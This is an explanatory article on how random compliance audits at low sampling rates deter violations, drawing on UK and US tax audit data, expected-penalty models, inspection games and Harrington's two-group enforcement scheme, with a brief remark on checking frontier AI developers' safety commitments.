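# Random compliance audits at low sampling rates: how far they deter, and what that means for frontier AI developers

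## What random audits at low rates are, and why programmes use them

A compliance audit checks whether a person or organisation has followed the rules. The auditor compares what the party reported with the evidence, such as bank statements and invoices for a tax return, or the state of the land for a farm subsidy. If the two disagree, the party may have to correct the fault, pay a penalty, or both.

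Authorities choose whom to audit in two main ways. In a risk-based audit, they choose a party because data suggest a violation, for instance by showing expenses far above what similar businesses claim. In a random audit, a computer draws a participant or record by lot from the full list, regardless of suspicion.

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, runs both random and risk-based audits. According to HMRC's *Enquiry Manual*, its analysts select a very small proportion of Self Assessment returns (those in which people declare their own income) at random for a full examination. Staff must never drop a selected case because it looks harmless, since the sample would then no longer be representative. They handle the case exactly as they would a risk-based one and do not tell the taxpayer or the accountant which kind it is.

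Cost is the main reason programmes check only a few cases. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) quotes average costs in the United States of $6,418 for a face-to-face tax audit and $564 for an audit by post. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, processed almost 162.8 million individual returns in fiscal 2025, according to *IRS highlights achievements in 2025 Data Book report* (WICPA, an accountants' association, 2026). At those average costs, auditing every return by post would take about $92 billion a year, and auditing every one in person more than $1 trillion. The IRS estimates that individuals underreported about $278 billion of tax a year between 2014 and 2016, so universal face-to-face audits would cost several times the underreported tax.

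Budgets can also shrink quickly. The IRS lost about 36 percent of its examination staff in 2025, according to CFO Brew's *IRS audit revenue fell 35% in FY 2025*.

### Estimating violations and deterring them

One of the two purposes of random audits is to estimate how common violations are. Risk-based audits cannot do this, because auditors choose cases where they expect to find violations. Advani's *Who does and doesn't pay taxes?* gives UK figures for both kinds of audit from 1999 to 2009. The share of risk-based audits in which HMRC found underpaid tax rose from 55 percent to about 75 percent, while the share in random audits moved between 30 and 40 percent and ended where it began. Anyone who looked only at the risk-based audits would have wrongly concluded that most taxpayers broke the rules and that matters were getting worse. HMRC had become better at picking its targets, partly by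 learning from the random audits which traits go with underpayment.

Random audits are a poor way to raise money from the people audited. Advani put the direct yield of a random audit at £830 on average and its cost at perhaps £2,500. Even with the extra tax that audited people declared in later years, the total stayed slightly below the cost. Targeted audits brought in £6,080 each by 2009. An authority that audits at random is therefore paying for information or deterrence.

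The other purpose is deterrence, because people who know they might be audited may be more likely to keep to the rules. According to *Tax checks and enquiries*, a guide from LITRG, a UK group that helps people on low incomes with tax, HMRC believes that some random checking encourages everyone to deal with their tax properly. But HMRC does not mention deterrence in the reasons it gives its own staff for random enquiries, which are to measure non-compliance, shape strategy, improve risk assessment and make sure that somebody looks at the parts of the population that seem safe.

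How large a programme needs to be depends on which of the two purposes it serves. The precision of an estimate depends on the number of audits and hardly at all on the size of the population. Deterrence depends on each participant's chance of being audited, and so on the share of the population audited. HMRC's random programme for small-business corporation tax rests on 337 tax returns from a population of about 5.1 million small businesses, as the campaign group TaxWatch points out in *Not just vape shops* (2026). A simple random sample of 337 can estimate a proportion near one half to within about five percentage points, which is good enough for many policy purposes, but 337 audits pose almost no threat to any one business.

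Even as a survey, the sample gives imprecise results. HMRC estimates that small businesses fail to pay between £9 billion and £23 billion in corporation tax. A few large cases tend to account for much of the missing tax. Advani reports that, among Self Assessment taxpayers found to have underpaid, fewer than 4 percent owed 42 percent of the missing money. A sample of a few hundred will contain only a handful of such cases, so one more or one fewer changes the estimated total.

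### General and specific deterrence

Ticket checks on trains can deter fare evasion in two ways. On a line without barriers, an inspector boards a few trains a day at times passengers cannot predict. Most passengers do not meet her on a given day, but they know she might come, and some buy a ticket for that reason. This is general deterrence, the effect of possible audits on everyone who might be audited. A passenger she catches and fines may also start buying tickets, which is specific deterrence, the effect of an audit on the later conduct of the party audited.

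If an authority audits one participant in 500 each year, specific deterrence from that year's audits affects only that participant. Even if the effect on them is strong, any large benefit has to come from general deterrence, which is harder to measure because everybody faces the threat of an audit and there is no obvious comparison group.

### From a violation to a penalty

Several things have to happen before a violation leads to a penalty, starting with the authority choosing the right party or record to audit. The sampling rate is the share of participants or records that the authority chooses in a period, usually a year. On the railway, it would be the share of journeys on which the inspector appears.

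The detection rate is the chance that an audit finds a violation that is there. A ticket inspector may glance at an expired ticket and hand it back, and cash income that never passed through a bank account may leave no trace for a tax auditor to find. In most programmes, nobody knows the detection rate well. The IRS estimates what its auditors miss by comparing how much different examiners find, using a random sample of about 13,000 returns a year. HMRC tried the same method, but its random programme supplied too few cases per examiner for it to work.

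If auditors don't know what share of violations they detect, they may not be able to tell whether a change in the violation rate is real. The share of small businesses that under-declared corporation tax rose from 20 percent in 2018–19 to 55 percent in 2022–23, according to HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2026). Part of that rise may reflect changes in how staff carry out and record the checks, and HMRC says it cannot reliably separate better measurement from worse behaviour. Similarly, a clean sample, meaning one in which the auditors found no violations, is good evidence of compliance only if they would have found the violations that were there.

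An inspector who detects a violation must then decide what to do about it. He may fine the passenger or simply sell him a ticket. The sanction rate is the share of detected violations that end in a penalty. In tax, much of what auditors find is error or carelessness, and the heaviest sanctions are rare. HMRC can charge penalties of up to 200 percent of the tax due, but its criminal investigations led to only 300 prosecutions in 2025–26, when it carried out 306,000 compliance checks.

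Follow-up delay is the time from a violation to its detection, and from detection to a penalty or correction. On a train, detection takes minutes. In tax, it commonly takes a year or more. Beer and colleagues note that audits often begin after the taxpayer has filed the following year's return, which may contain the same fault. Settling a case takes longer still, and HMRC says it can take many years for mid-sized and large companies.

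The look-back period is how far into the past an audit can examine and penalise conduct. It partly helps the authority, because a false return that escapes audit this year may still be audited next year or the year after. It also delays final audit rates. The latest year for which the IRS gives settled figures is 2021, because its auditors could still open returns from later years.

### Current audit rates

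In the United States, the IRS began about 43,000 audits of individuals with incomes above $400,000 in fiscal 2025 and about 264,000 of individuals at or below that level, according to figures from the Treasury's tax inspector reported by Taxgirl (2026). That is about one audit for every 530 returns processed that year. The previous year's counts were 58,000 and 329,000, which implies a fall of about a fifth, although the inspector puts it at 30 percent. The reports do not explain the difference, but either way the audit rate for individuals as a whole is well below 1 percent. *Compliance presence*, part of the IRS's yearly Data Book, shows a much higher rate for the very rich.

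Most of these audits are risk-based. HMRC, citing a 2019 IRS document, puts the US random sample at about 13,000 returns. If the sample is still that size, it makes up roughly 4 percent of new audits of individuals and covers about one return in 12,500.

A UK rate is harder to calculate because the 306,000 checks in 2025–26 covered many taxes. HMRC received 11.48 million Self Assessment returns by the January 2026 deadline. If every check had covered a different one of those returns, the rate would have been 2.7 percent, so the actual rate for those returns must be lower. The number of checks has fallen from 361,000 before the pandemic, according to TaxWatch's *The best spent money in Whitehall?* (2026).

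The best UK evidence on the split between random and risk-based audits is older. Advani counted almost 35,000 random audits of Self Assessment taxpayers between 1999 and 2009, a little over 3,000 a year among some 10 million people. HMRC carried out dozens of risk-based audits for each random one, and more than a hundred in the early years. It has since cut the random samples behind two of its small-business estimates, so it now averages those results over several years (HMRC, *Tax gaps*, 2026, summary chapter).

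| Group | Period | Share audited | Selection | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US individuals, income of $10 million or more | Tax year 2021 | 6.6% | Mostly risk-based | IRS |
| US individuals, $5 million to $10 million | Tax year 2021 | 3.9% | Mostly risk-based | IRS |
| US individuals, $1 million to $5 million | Tax year 2021 | 0.9% | Mostly risk-based | IRS |
| US individuals, all incomes | Fiscal 2025 | About 0.19% | Mostly risk-based | Calculated from Taxgirl and WICPA |
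| US individuals, random sample only | Sample size as of 2019, returns of fiscal 2025 | About 0.008% | Random | Calculated from HMRC and WICPA |
| UK Self Assessment, all audits | Tax year 2008–09 | 1.4% | Mostly risk-based | Advani |
| UK Self Assessment, random audits only | Yearly average, 1999–2009 | About 0.03% | Random | Calculated from Advani |
| UK small businesses, corporation tax | Estimate of June 2026 | About 0.007% | Random | TaxWatch |

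The last figure probably understates the rate, since the 5.1 million small businesses include sole traders, who do not file corporation tax returns. In a 2023 International Monetary Fund comparison, which TaxWatch also quotes, the UK had 17 random audits per 100,000 businesses and other countries had around 100, or 0.1 percent. The US farm programme checks about 1 percent of farm tracts a year, which is a high rate by these standards.

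Other checks on taxpayers complicate any lesson from tax audits. The IRS also compares returns by computer with what employers and banks report, and in fiscal 2025 it closed 987,460 cases that began with a mismatch, nearly twice its 497,621 audits. For an employee who leaves out wages, the risk of being caught is therefore far higher than the audit rate. Audits are closer to being the only check on the self-employed, who comply much less. In the UK's random audits, 59 percent of people who declared only self-employment income had underpaid, against 16 percent of those who declared only a pension.

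Low rates are also typical of programmes with very many participants. By contrast, HMRC assigns managers to about 2,000 of the largest businesses, and at any one time it is investigating around half of the UK's largest businesses. That precedent would be relevant to anyone checking the safety commitments of frontier AI developers (the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level), because there are few of them. Safety commitments here are developers' promises or legal duties about testing, securing, reporting or restricting those models.

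Nearly two-thirds of the people in the UK random audits had paid what they owed, as far as the auditors could tell, even though cheating looks financially worthwhile. An ordinary taxpayer can expect an audit once in several hundred years, the examiner may miss the fault, and the bill arrives long after the return. Fear of an audit may explain some of this compliance, and so may employers' reports, habit or honesty. Anyone designing such a programme needs to know how much compliance the audits produce, and therefore when a small chance of a late penalty changes behaviour.

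## Calculating the chance of a penalty and how large the penalty must be

Suppose the owner of a small business can save £1,000 by ignoring a rule, and cares only about money. Her choice depends on the size of the penalty and her chance of having to pay it. Becker (1974) built an economic theory of law enforcement on this kind of choice in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968. He assumed that a person commits an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and resources some other way.

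### The expected-penalty rule

The calculation needs six quantities:

- G is the gain from the violation.
- F is the size of the penalty.
- s is the sampling rate.
- d is the detection rate.
- r is the sanction rate.
- p is the chance of a penalty, which equals s × d × r.

The expected penalty is the chance of a penalty, p, multiplied by its size, F. A purely self-interested party complies when p × F is at least G, its gain from breaking the rules, so F must be at least G divided by p. This assumes the party is risk-neutral, so that a 1 percent chance of losing £100 is exactly as bad as losing £1 for certain.

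A programme might audit 1 percent of participants a year, detect 80 percent of the violations among those it audits, and penalise 20 percent of the violations it detects. The chance of a penalty is then 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.0016, or one in 625, so the penalty must be 625 times the gain. To deter the business owner from breaking the rules to save £1,000, it would have to be £625,000. If the authority penalised every violation it detected, the chance would rise to one in 125 and the necessary penalty would fall to £125,000.

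Making violators repay what they gained barely reduces the penalty needed to deter them. If the owner had to repay the £1,000 whenever an auditor found the violation, she would have a 0.8 percent chance of repaying it, at an average cost of £8. The penalty would still have to offset the other £992, and with a one in 625 chance of being imposed, it would have to be £620,000. None of these figures is adjusted for delay, so a penalty that is years away would have to be larger to deter a party that discounts the future.

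According to Becker, raising the probability of a penalty and raising its size by the same percentage have equal effects only on risk-neutral people. Risk-averse people respond more to the size, and people who enjoy risk respond more to the probability. Becker inferred that criminals enjoy risk because early studies of seven serious crimes in the United States usually found that probability had the larger effect. But the same pattern would appear if offenders knew little about sentences or gave them little thought.

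### Which rate is cheapest to raise

The chance of a penalty is the product of the three rates, so doubling any one of them doubles that chance and halves the penalty needed. A detection rate of 80 percent can rise by only a quarter, which would reduce the multiple from 625 to 500. A sanction rate of 20 percent can rise fivefold, and the sampling rate could in principle rise a hundredfold, but every extra audit costs money.

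If the programme has 100,000 participants and pays $6,418 per audit, the average that Beer and colleagues quote for a face-to-face tax audit, its 1,000 audits cost about $6.4 million a year. Raising the sampling rate to 5 percent would add 4,000 audits and $25.7 million. If 30 percent of participants are breaking the rules, the original 1,000 audits reach 300 violators and detect 240 of them, and the authority penalises 48. Penalising the other 192 as well would raise the chance of a penalty fivefold, as much as raising the sampling rate to 5 percent would. It would also be cheaper than the extra audits unless each additional penalty cost more than about $134,000 in staff and legal time.

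So a designer should normally look at the sanction rate first. A low rate may be justified, though, because much of what auditors find is honest error. Penalising mistakes may make people more careful, but it doesn't raise the risk of a penalty for someone who cheats on purpose. The relevant figure for deterring deliberate violations is the share of those detected that end in a penalty, which can't be calculated from the overall sanction rate alone.

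Alternatively, the programme could carry out about 11 postal audits, at $564 each, for the price of one visit. If the sanction rate stayed the same, the postal audits would create a higher chance of a penalty as long as they found more than about 7 percent of violations, compared with the 80 percent that visits find. But that 7 percent is an average detection rate over all kinds of violation. A party that knows what a postal audit cannot reveal, such as unrecorded cash sales, can choose violations with a detection rate close to zero.

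### Catching at least one of several violations

The odds change when a party breaks the rules many times. Suppose it keeps thousands of records, k of them contain a violation, and the auditor draws records by lot at rate s. Any one violation comes to light with probability s × d, so it escapes with probability 1 − sd. If the draws and the auditor's successes are independent, all k violations escape with probability (1 − sd) multiplied by itself k times. The chance of catching at least one is therefore:

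1 − (1 − sd)^k

With a detection rate of 80 percent, the formula gives these results:

| Number of violations | 0.1% of records sampled | 1% sampled | 5% sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08% | 0.8% | 4% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 7.7% | 33.5% |
| 100 | 7.7% | 55.2% | 98.3% |
| 500 | 33.0% | 98.2% | Over 99.9% |

Sampling 1 percent of records is therefore a good way to detect routine falsification, but it is very unlikely to find a single record that a firm falsified to hide something serious. An auditor would need to sample 62.5 percent of the records to have an even chance of catching a single violation, and would still miss it one time in five after checking every record.

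The formula fails if auditors sample participants instead of records. A tax return with 100 false entries reaches an auditor only if the authority picks that return, so at a 1 percent sampling rate the chance of catching any of them cannot exceed 1 percent. The chance of being caught then depends on the number of years in which the person cheats. Someone who files a false return every year for 40 years has a 27.5 percent chance that an audit exposes at least one of them. The formula can also fail because detections are not independent. If a firm hides all its violations by one method that auditors cannot see through, it is no more likely to be caught with a hundred violations than with one.

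A high chance of catching at least one violation does not automatically deter a firm, because its gains also grow with each violation. A firm that breaks a rule 100 times and gains £1,000 each time makes £100,000. If it pays only for the violations that auditors find, each one carries a 0.16 percent chance of a penalty, so the penalty for each must be 625 times its gain. If one penalised violation instead exposes the firm to a penalty for the whole course of conduct, a penalty of about 6.8 times the total gain is enough, because the chance that at least one of the 100 violations leads to a penalty is 14.8 percent. An authority that samples records should therefore have the power to extend an audit once it finds a violation, and to penalise any others it then finds.

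### What limits the penalty

Raising the chance of a penalty costs money because the authority needs more inspectors and courts, while raising a fine costs almost nothing. Becker concluded that, if offenders were risk-neutral, society would do best to bring the chance of a penalty close to zero and make the penalty enormous. He thought this saving might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries caught few criminals but punished them severely. Regulators cannot go far towards rare, enormous penalties, for several reasons.

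The law usually caps the penalty. HMRC's maximum penalty is 200 percent of the tax due, so a tax evader pays at most three times what he tried to save, counting the tax itself. With that maximum, the chance of having to pay must be at least one in three to make evasion unprofitable on average. If the chance is one in 625, a violator would have to pay 625 times what he tried to save, which is about 200 times the most he can be charged.

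Most parties also could not pay a penalty of several hundred times the gain. A person with £100,000 can lose no more than £100,000, and at a 0.16 percent chance that is an expected penalty of £160. Any violation worth more than £160 would be profitable on average, however large the legal fine. Risk aversion makes fines deter slightly more. If a person's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, a common assumption in economics, a fine of about £100,800 would deter her from a £1,000 gain, but it would leave her with about £200. Prison can deter people who have no money, but the rest of society must pay for the guards, buildings and food.

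Proportionality also limits how large a penalty can be, for practical as well as moral reasons. Few legal systems would accept a £625,000 fine for a violation that saved £1,000. If the fine for a small violation already takes everything a firm owns, the firm has no reason to avoid a larger violation. Sandmo's *An Evasive Topic* quotes Adam Smith's remark that tax penalties may ruin people and so end the community's benefit from their capital.

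Even when the law allows a harsh penalty, officials may not impose it. Becker noted that judges or juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment seems too severe. This can cancel the effect of a tougher law. If a tenfold increase in the fine causes the sanction rate to drop from 20 percent to 2 percent, the expected penalty stays the same.

### Why so many people comply anyway

By this reasoning, almost everyone should cheat. In 1972, Allingham and Sandmo published the standard version of this argument for the case of income tax. In their model, the taxpayer chooses how much income to hide. She pays tax at rate t on the income she declares and at a higher rate, θ, on any hidden income the authority finds. Sandmo explains in a later review that she gains by hiding some income whenever t is greater than p × θ, which is the expected-penalty rule applied to each pound of income. Risk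 aversion limits how much she hides, but it does not change this condition, because she can hide as little as she likes.

If θ is twice t, hiding income pays unless the chance of discovery is at least one half. Sandmo puts realistic audit rates well below 10 percent. Yet in the United States underreporting was only 16.7 percent of the individual income tax owed in 2014–2016, according to the official estimate that Beer and colleagues quote.

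Part of the answer is that most people's chance of being caught is higher than the audit rate. As Sandmo points out, an employee whose employer reports her wages is virtually certain to be found out if she omits them. Bérgolo, Ceni and colleagues (2017) argue in *Tax Audits as Scarecrows*, citing a Danish field experiment, that the threat of an audit is irrelevant when a computer will correct the return anyway. But in the UK's random audits, about 41 percent of people with only self-employment income had not underpaid, and third-party reports cannot explain most of these cases.

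Perhaps these people overestimate the chance of an audit. Sandmo mentions data suggesting that taxpayers' estimates may be much higher than the true frequency. Their estimates would have to be very high, around one half in his example, to make honesty the better financial choice.

Bérgolo and colleagues tested whether businesses weigh the odds in this way. They worked with Uruguay's tax authority, which sent letters to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms. The firms paid value added tax (VAT), and the authority could check their paper invoices only through an audit. Some firms received a routine letter. Others received the same letter with the chance of an audit in the next three years and the usual penalty rate added. In the first year, firms given these statistics paid about 7 percent more tax than firms sent the routine letter. The effect was half as large in the second year and no longer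 statistically significant.

The firms that received the statistics paid more, but other findings contradict the model's explanation for this. In a survey some months later, these firms thought an audit less likely than the other firms did. The stated chance of an audit also varied randomly between letters, because the researchers calculated it from random samples of fifty similar firms, so one letter might give 8 percent and another 15 percent. Firms that read a higher figure paid no more than firms that read a lower one, and the stated penalty rate made no difference either. In a separate group, the letters announced a 25 percent or a 50 percent chance of an audit, and the firms facing the higher chance paid no more than those facing the lower one.

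Bérgolo and colleagues conclude that the mention of an audit frightens people, who then neglect how likely one is. Fear of audits is probably not the only reason the letters raised payments, since a letter about the public services the country loses to evasion also raised them by 5.1 percent in the first year. The finding also may not apply to every regulated party. A large company whose advisers calculate the risk may react quite differently from the owner of a small firm who opens an alarming letter.

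Norms are the other main explanation. Sandmo adds them to the model in two ways, as a bad conscience about cheating and as the disgrace of being found out. The difference matters a great deal at low audit rates, because a cheat suffers a bad conscience whether or not anyone finds out, but disgrace only if discovered. If the chance of discovery is 1 percent, a disgrace that the taxpayer would pay £10,000 to avoid adds only £100 to the expected cost of cheating. If the tax rate is 40 percent and the charge on hidden income is 80 percent, then at the same 1 percent chance of discovery, hiding a pound saves 40 pence in tax and brings an expected charge of 0.8 pence. Guilt worth another 39.2 pence per pound would be enough to keep the taxpayer honest.

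Because nobody observes conscience directly, it can be used to explain any level of compliance, but compliance is still hard to explain without it. Third-party reporting explains most of the honesty of employees and pensioners, but the evidence does not show whether the self-employed are honest out of conscience or an exaggerated fear of audits. Bérgolo and colleagues note that most US taxpayers say the threat of an audit is a major reason they don't cheat.

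The expected-penalty rule therefore gives the penalty needed to deter a party that has no scruples and knows the chance of being caught. Many participants will comply even if the penalty is much smaller. But Sandmo also shows that adding conscience or disgrace to the model changes only who cheats. Those who cheat still hide less when the chance of discovery or the penalty rises.

### When participants can leave

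So far, the only choice has been between complying and cheating. Landlords, licence holders and farmers who claim subsidies can also give up the regulated activity, and may do so if penalties get tougher. *Unexpected Effects of Expected Sanctions* (Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov, 2020) shows how these exits can leave fewer people complying than before.

In their example, the authority inspects everyone but judges three cases in four correctly, so a quarter of those who comply are penalised by mistake and a quarter of violators escape the penalty. Put into pounds, the penalty is £1,000, and complying costs each participant between nothing and £1,000, with all amounts equally common. Some participants gain £1,500 from the activity and others £500.

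A person who complies pays the cost of compliance plus an expected £250 in mistaken penalties, while a violator pays an expected £750 in penalties. In the high-gain group everybody takes part, and the half whose compliance costs are below £500 comply. In the low-gain group violating would lose money, so the quarter whose compliance costs are below £250 take part and comply, and the rest stay out.

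The authority now doubles the penalty to £2,000. Everyone in the high-gain group complies, as the simple rule predicts. But mistaken penalties now cost a compliant participant £500 on average, which cancels the low-gain group's entire benefit, so everyone in that group leaves. If 200 of 1,000 people are in the high-gain group and the other 800 are in the low-gain group, the number who comply falls from 300 to 200. The number of violators falls from 100 to zero, so the compliance rate among those who remain rises from 75 percent to 100 percent. An authority that tracked only this rate would see a complete success and miss the fall in the number who comply.

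The argument depends on auditors making mistakes, since a penalty that never fell on compliant participants would not drive them away. Even rare mistakes matter at low sampling rates, because penalties must be large to deter. Suppose auditors check 1 percent of participants each year and wrongly penalise 1 percent of the compliant ones they check. Each compliant participant then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistaken penalty each year. If the penalty is £625,000, this risk costs them £62.50 a year on average, though a cautious participant may worry more about the chance of ruin than the average cost.

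Raising the audit rate can have a different effect from raising the penalty because, as Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov (2021) observe in *Certainty and Severity of Sanctions*, a preliminary draft, passing an audit is often worth something. A property developer who is unsure whether a low tax rate applies to his profits may learn from an audit that it does, and can then rely on it in later years. A firm that passes several inspections may earn a low-risk rating and fewer inspections. More frequent audits make both the reward and the penalty more likely, whereas a larger fine increases only the penalty. If passing is worth £1,000 and the penalty is £1,000, doubling the audit rate strengthens the incentive to comply as much as tripling the penalty.

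When people are free to leave, larger fines and more frequent audits can have opposite effects on whether compliant people take part. A larger fine discourages them, because they might be fined by mistake. More audits can attract them if the expected reward for passing outweighs the expected cost of a mistaken penalty. Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov's later article, *Optimal Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), concludes that the largest possible sanction may not be the best one in such programmes, and that more frequent audits may even lower the cost of enforcement.

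How much this matters depends on how easily participants can leave and whether their leaving does harm. Few people will give up earning a living to avoid a tax audit, but a farmer can decline a subsidy if the risk of a ruinous penalty for a mistake outweighs the payment. If the subsidy was meant to protect soil or wetlands, that farm's land then loses the protection, and the authority has no further right to inspect it.

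## Choosing whom to audit: by lot, by risk or by past record

In the calculations so far, every participant had the same chance of an audit. An authority can also give some participants a higher chance, because data suggest they are breaking the rules or because it has caught them before. If its budget is fixed, each extra audit of one group means one fewer audit of another.

### Selection by lot and by risk

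Random selection needs only a complete list of participants and an honest draw. It lets the authority estimate how common violations are, leaves nobody on the list sure of escaping an audit, and stops inspectors from sparing their friends. But it spreads audits thinly and uses many of them on people who comply.

Oestreich (2012), in *Improving Audit Mechanisms for Environmental Information Disclosure Programs*, gives an example from Ontario, where the environment ministry could carry out about 5,000 inspections a year among at least 125,000 facilities. If inspections were spread evenly, each facility would have a 4 percent chance of being inspected in a given year. If honest reporting of its pollution would cost a firm $10,000 in lost business and the penalty for underreporting is $100,000, the expected penalty is only $4,000, so the firm is better off underreporting.

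Risk-based selection needs data that predict violations. Suppose an authority can audit 1,000 of 100,000 participants, and its audits catch every violator they examine. Its computer flags 10,000 participants as risky, and 60 percent of them are breaking the rules, compared with 10 percent of the other 90,000. Auditing at random would find about 150 violators, while auditing only flagged participants would find about 600.

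But the 90,000 unflagged participants include 9,000 violators, more than the 6,000 among the flagged. If the authority never audits unflagged participants, their chance of a penalty is zero, so no penalty is large enough to deter them.

Participants may also learn what triggers an audit. An accountant with hundreds of clients can see whose returns the authority picks. If the computer flags unusually high expenses, a cheat can claim slightly less and hide some income instead. Suppose half of the 6,000 flagged violators do this. The violation rate among those still flagged falls from 60 percent to 43 percent. The authority might mistake this for an improvement, although the number of violators hasn't changed.

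### The inspection game

How often an authority audits also depends on what it gains by auditing. Game theorists study this with the inspection game, in which an authority decides whether to audit and a firm decides whether to comply, neither knowing what the other will do.

Suppose the firm gains £1,000 by violating a rule but must pay a £5,000 penalty if the authority audits it. An audit costs the authority £400. Unless an audit stops it in time, a violation does £4,000 of harm, which the authority counts as its own loss. The penalty goes to the treasury, so the authority gains nothing from it.

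| | Authority audits | Authority does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | Firm: 0; authority: −£400 | Firm: 0; authority: 0 |
| Firm violates | Firm: −£4,000; authority: −£400 | Firm: +£1,000; authority: −£4,000 |

If the authority always audited, the firm would comply, and the authority could then save £400 by not auditing. If it never audited, the firm would violate, and the authority would do better to audit. According to *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), games of this kind have only one equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. At that equilibrium, both sides choose at random with fixed odds, so some audits and some violations always occur.

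Each side's odds must leave the other side indifferent between its two options:

- If the authority audits with probability q, the firm expects to gain 1,000 − 5,000q from violating. This equals zero, its payoff from complying, when q is 0.2.
- If the firm violates with probability v, the authority expects to lose 4,000v by not auditing. This equals the £400 cost of an audit when v is 0.1.

The authority therefore audits 20 percent of the time and the firm violates 10 percent of the time. In a large population, this could mean that one firm in ten is violating at any moment.

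Now suppose the penalty doubles to £10,000. At a 20 percent audit rate, a firm that violated would lose £1,000 on average, so it would comply. But the authority would then be paying for audits that find nothing, so it would audit less. Once the rate fell below 10 percent, violating would be profitable again. In the new equilibrium, the authority audits half as often and firms violate just as often as before, because the violation rate depends only on the cost of an audit and the harm it prevents. Halving the cost of an audit would halve the violation rate.

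This result depends on who keeps the penalty. If the authority kept it, a larger penalty would make auditing more attractive, and the violation rate would fall from 4.4 percent with a £5,000 penalty to 2.9 percent with a £10,000 one.

An authority can do much better by committing to an audit rate in advance. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes a finding by the game theorist Maschler that an inspector who does this can inspect with essentially the same probability as without the commitment, yet the other side will certainly comply as long as inspections remain. In the example, the authority would announce a rate of 20 percent, or slightly more, and every firm would comply. It would spend £80 per firm on average, instead of losing £400 per firm in audit costs and harm. The condition that inspections remain matters in practice, because firms that can see an authority has used up its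 yearly quota by October face no risk of an audit in November.

Commitment also makes larger penalties useful again. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) shows that an authority that commits can respond to a larger penalty by lowering its audit rate in proportion, without changing how anyone behaves. With a £10,000 penalty, the authority in the example could keep every firm compliant at a 10 percent audit rate, at a cost of £40 per firm.

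The audit rate should be slightly above the point at which participants do equally well by lying or telling the truth. In one example from Das and colleagues, that point is 25 percent. At exactly that rate, participants might all lie, which would leave the authority with a payoff of 0.25. At a slightly higher rate, they all tell the truth, and the authority's payoff is close to 1.875.

The commitment to audit is hard to keep because, once everyone complies, each audit looks like a waste of money and somebody will suggest doing fewer. A minimum rate set in law would help, as would a rule like HMRC's against dropping randomly selected cases.

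### Harrington's two groups

An authority can also base the chance of an audit on what it found last time. The economist Winston Harrington analysed such a scheme in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988) to explain a puzzle in US pollution control. *Regulatory dealing*, a later article, describes the same puzzle. Firms complied much of the time, even though the Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursued the violators it found and the penalties it threatened were small compared with the cost of complying.

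The scheme works as follows:

1. The authority divides firms into two groups. It inspects group 1 rarely and group 2 often, and may charge higher penalties in group 2.
2. If it catches a group 1 firm violating, it fines the firm and moves it to group 2.
3. If it inspects a group 2 firm and finds it compliant, it moves the firm back to group 1 with a fixed probability.
4. If it catches a group 2 firm violating, the firm pays the higher fine and stays where it is.

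Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the scheme in a laboratory, and one of their set-ups shows why it can work. Complying costs a firm 200 per round. Group 1 firms face a 20 percent chance of inspection and a fine of 50, while group 2 firms face a 50 percent chance and a fine of 300. A firm that passes an inspection in group 2 has a 90 percent chance of returning to group 1. After each round, the game has a 90 percent chance of continuing.

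In group 2, a firm that violates pays an average of 150 in fines, which is 50 less than complying costs in any single round. But a firm that complies has a 45 percent chance of returning to group 1, where it can violate at an average cost of 10 in fines. Returning saves it about 277 over the rest of the game, and the chance of returning is worth about 112 today. That is more than the 50 it would save by violating now, so the firm complies. If passing an inspection gave only a 10 percent chance of return, that chance would be worth about 22 and the firm would violate.

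Harrington's scheme does not make such a firm comply in group 1. Besides being fined, a firm that violates there is at worst moved for a time to group 2, where it can always choose to comply, at the same cost it would have paid to comply in group 1. It will therefore comply in group 1 only if the expected fine there exceeds that cost.

The scheme can still deter more firms at a low average rate. Suppose, using the Ontario figures, that inspectors find every violation and that every firm that passes in group 2 returns to group 1. The ministry could inspect 2.5 percent of group 1 and 10 percent of group 2. In the long run, group 1 would have 100,000 firms and group 2 would have 25,000, with 2,500 inspections in each and 2,500 firms moving each way every year. The expected penalty in group 2 would be $10,000, equal to the cost of honest reporting, so the added prospect of returning to group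 1 would be enough to make its 25,000 firms report honestly. An even 4 percent rate would persuade none. The 100,000 firms in group 1 would go on underreporting.

Cason and Gangadharan describe a variant, proposed by Friesen in 2003, in which the authority does not inspect group 1. It moves firms from group 1 to group 2 by lot, whatever their conduct, and firms leave group 2 by passing an inspection. With the Ontario figures, the ministry could keep 50,000 firms in group 2 at a 10 percent inspection rate, and all of them would have reason to report honestly. In an earlier laboratory comparison, Friesen's rule needed slightly fewer inspections, while Harrington's did well on compliance per inspection.

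### The laboratory test

Cason and Gangadharan recruited 114 students, who each made 61 choices between complying and violating for real money. The researchers varied the cost of complying and the chance of returning to group 1. According to the theory, a student in group 2 should either always comply or always violate, depending on these two numbers. The students' behaviour changed far less sharply:

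| Cost of complying | Chance of return after passing an inspection | Predicted violations in group 2 | Observed violations in group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 0% | 18% |
| 100 | 10% | 0% | 22% |
| 200 | 90% | 0% | 37% |
| 200 | 10% | 100% | 49% |
| 375 | 90% | 100% | 64% |
| 375 | 10% | 100% | 81% |

As the theory predicted, students violated more when complying cost more and when they had less chance of leaving group 2. In group 1, where the theory predicted they would always violate at all three of these costs, they did so between 73 and 93 percent of the time. The prospect of leaving group 2 also reduced violations when complying cost 375, where the theory predicted no effect.

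Cason and Gangadharan explain the pattern by assuming that people make mistakes, but make them less often when they cost more. A model that uses a single number for how error-prone people are predicted every observed violation rate to within 14 percentage points. In Harrington's cheapest version of the scheme, firms in group 2 only just prefer to comply, so if people make mistakes of this kind, only about half would comply. An authority should therefore make violating cost clearly more than complying.

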